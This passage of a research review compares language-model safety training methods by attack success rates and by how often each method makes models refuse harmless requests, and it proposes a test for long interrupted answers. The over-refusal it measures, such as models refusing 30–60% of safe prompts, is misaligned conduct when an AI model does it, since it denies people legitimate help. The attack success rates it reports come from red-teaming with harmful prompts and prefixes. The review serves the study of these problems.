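The instruction used for harmful requests also affects how often the trained model refuses needlessly. Fu and colleagues chose it by its flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which it turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. In small training runs, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of WildBenign requests after learning from the weakest of three instructions and 23.5% after learning from the strongest. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from almost zero to 19.0%. Fu and colleagues report that instructions with higher flip rates made the trained models safer, but these results contradict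 their claim that needless refusals did not increase correspondingly.

The form of the loss involves a similar tradeoff. Using only $D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$ on Qwen3-0.6B reduced harmful answers from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised needless refusals from 6.4% to 10.3%.

### Comparing three ways to train refusal

A safer model doesn't always refuse a larger share of harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training on examples with safety reasoning before the decision to answer or refuse, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses no reference model. Each cell gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, then the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

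| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the worst result on both measures for all three models. Adding reasoning to the examples made the models safer and reduced needless refusals, almost eliminating them on Gemma. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's needless refusal rate was 0% to 2.0% with reasoning and 30.4% to 41.6% without it, so chance can't explain the difference. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled because it used about 11,000 training prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000.

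The team also looked for the parts of each network that produce a refusal by transferring internal activity between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how much this changed the model's tendency to refuse. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had a large effect after supervised training. After training with reasoning, one of the network's other processing blocks dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many blocks.

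Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried combined three desirable properties: refusal distributed across many network components rather than a few fragile ones, safety without a loss of general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. Their results suggest trade-offs among these properties but don't prove that the trade-offs are unavoidable. A refusal that depends on many components can still fail after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, so these results don't measure how making refusal persist deeper into an answer affects capability or needless refusals.

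### Do recovery-trained models refuse too much?

The most direct evidence comes from *Any-Depth Alignment*, which tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples. After harmful prefixes of 500 tokens, this model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat model. Yet it refused 12.8% of safe XSTest prompts, slightly fewer than the chat model's 14.0%, and almost nothing on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

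The difference on XSTest is only three prompts out of 250, too few to show that recovery training reduces needless refusals. It does suggest that refusal can be made much deeper without adding many needless refusals. But the paper says that recovery training substantially increases over-refusal, often to double-digit rates, and reports higher over-refusal on Llama-2. Gemma's over-refusal rate was already in double digits before recovery training.

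Methods that don't aim for recovery can cause far more needless refusals, so high rates are not specific to deep methods. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original model refused 1.6% of safe XSTest prompts. The version trained with SafePath, which adds a short safety statement at the start of the reasoning, refused 41.2%, and the version trained with STAR-1, which uses a thousand examples of safety reasoning, refused 36.4%.

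XSTest alone can miss needless refusals, however. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the smaller R1 model trained with ThinkSafe refused 0.8% of XSTest prompts but 27.0% of WildBenign prompts. A recovery-trained model that does well on XSTest might do just as badly on other benchmarks.

### Interrupted answers and other blind spots

Many capability tests are too narrow to show whether deep refusal reduces capability. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 MMLU questions from five subjects. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a five-point loss could go unnoticed. AIME 2024, one of the tests used for SAVeR², has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

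HellaSwag, which Zhao and colleagues used for W-DOOR, is multiple choice, so a model could stop partway through every long answer and still get a perfect score. The same is true of MMLU when the answer is a single letter. AlpacaEval, on which Qi and colleagues found a small loss after recovery training, uses full answers, but mostly to ordinary requests that don't involve dangerous material.

Many harmless answers contain text that could resemble a harmful prefix. A historian might ask for an analysis of a propaganda speech, with quotations. A moderator might need a translation of a threat, and a nurse might ask which drug combinations are lethal. A model with strong recovery might stop in the middle of such an answer, which Young concedes can be worse than finishing it.

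Even a small error rate at each token would interrupt many long answers. If a model has a 0.1% chance of wrongly switching to a refusal at each token, it interrupts about 5% of 50-token answers but 39% of 500-token answers. Testing it only on short answers would greatly underestimate how often it interrupts long ones.

The closest available evidence concerns external safety filters that check an answer every few tokens as the model writes it. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 1.3% of answers on XSTest, the standard over-refusal test, but 13.2% on MMLU and 6.7% on HumanEval. This shows that a system can do well on XSTest and still raise false alarms on ordinary tasks, though the result comes from a filter rather than a recovery-trained model.

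A proper test would start with harmless requests whose correct answers quote or discuss dangerous material. Researchers would supply each answer up to the end of the dangerous passage, let the model continue, and count how often it refuses. They would compare the recovery-trained model with a copy trained on the same harmless data but without recovery examples. They would also need to test harmful requests whose answers contain the same passages, because a model that never recovers could pass on the harmless requests alone.
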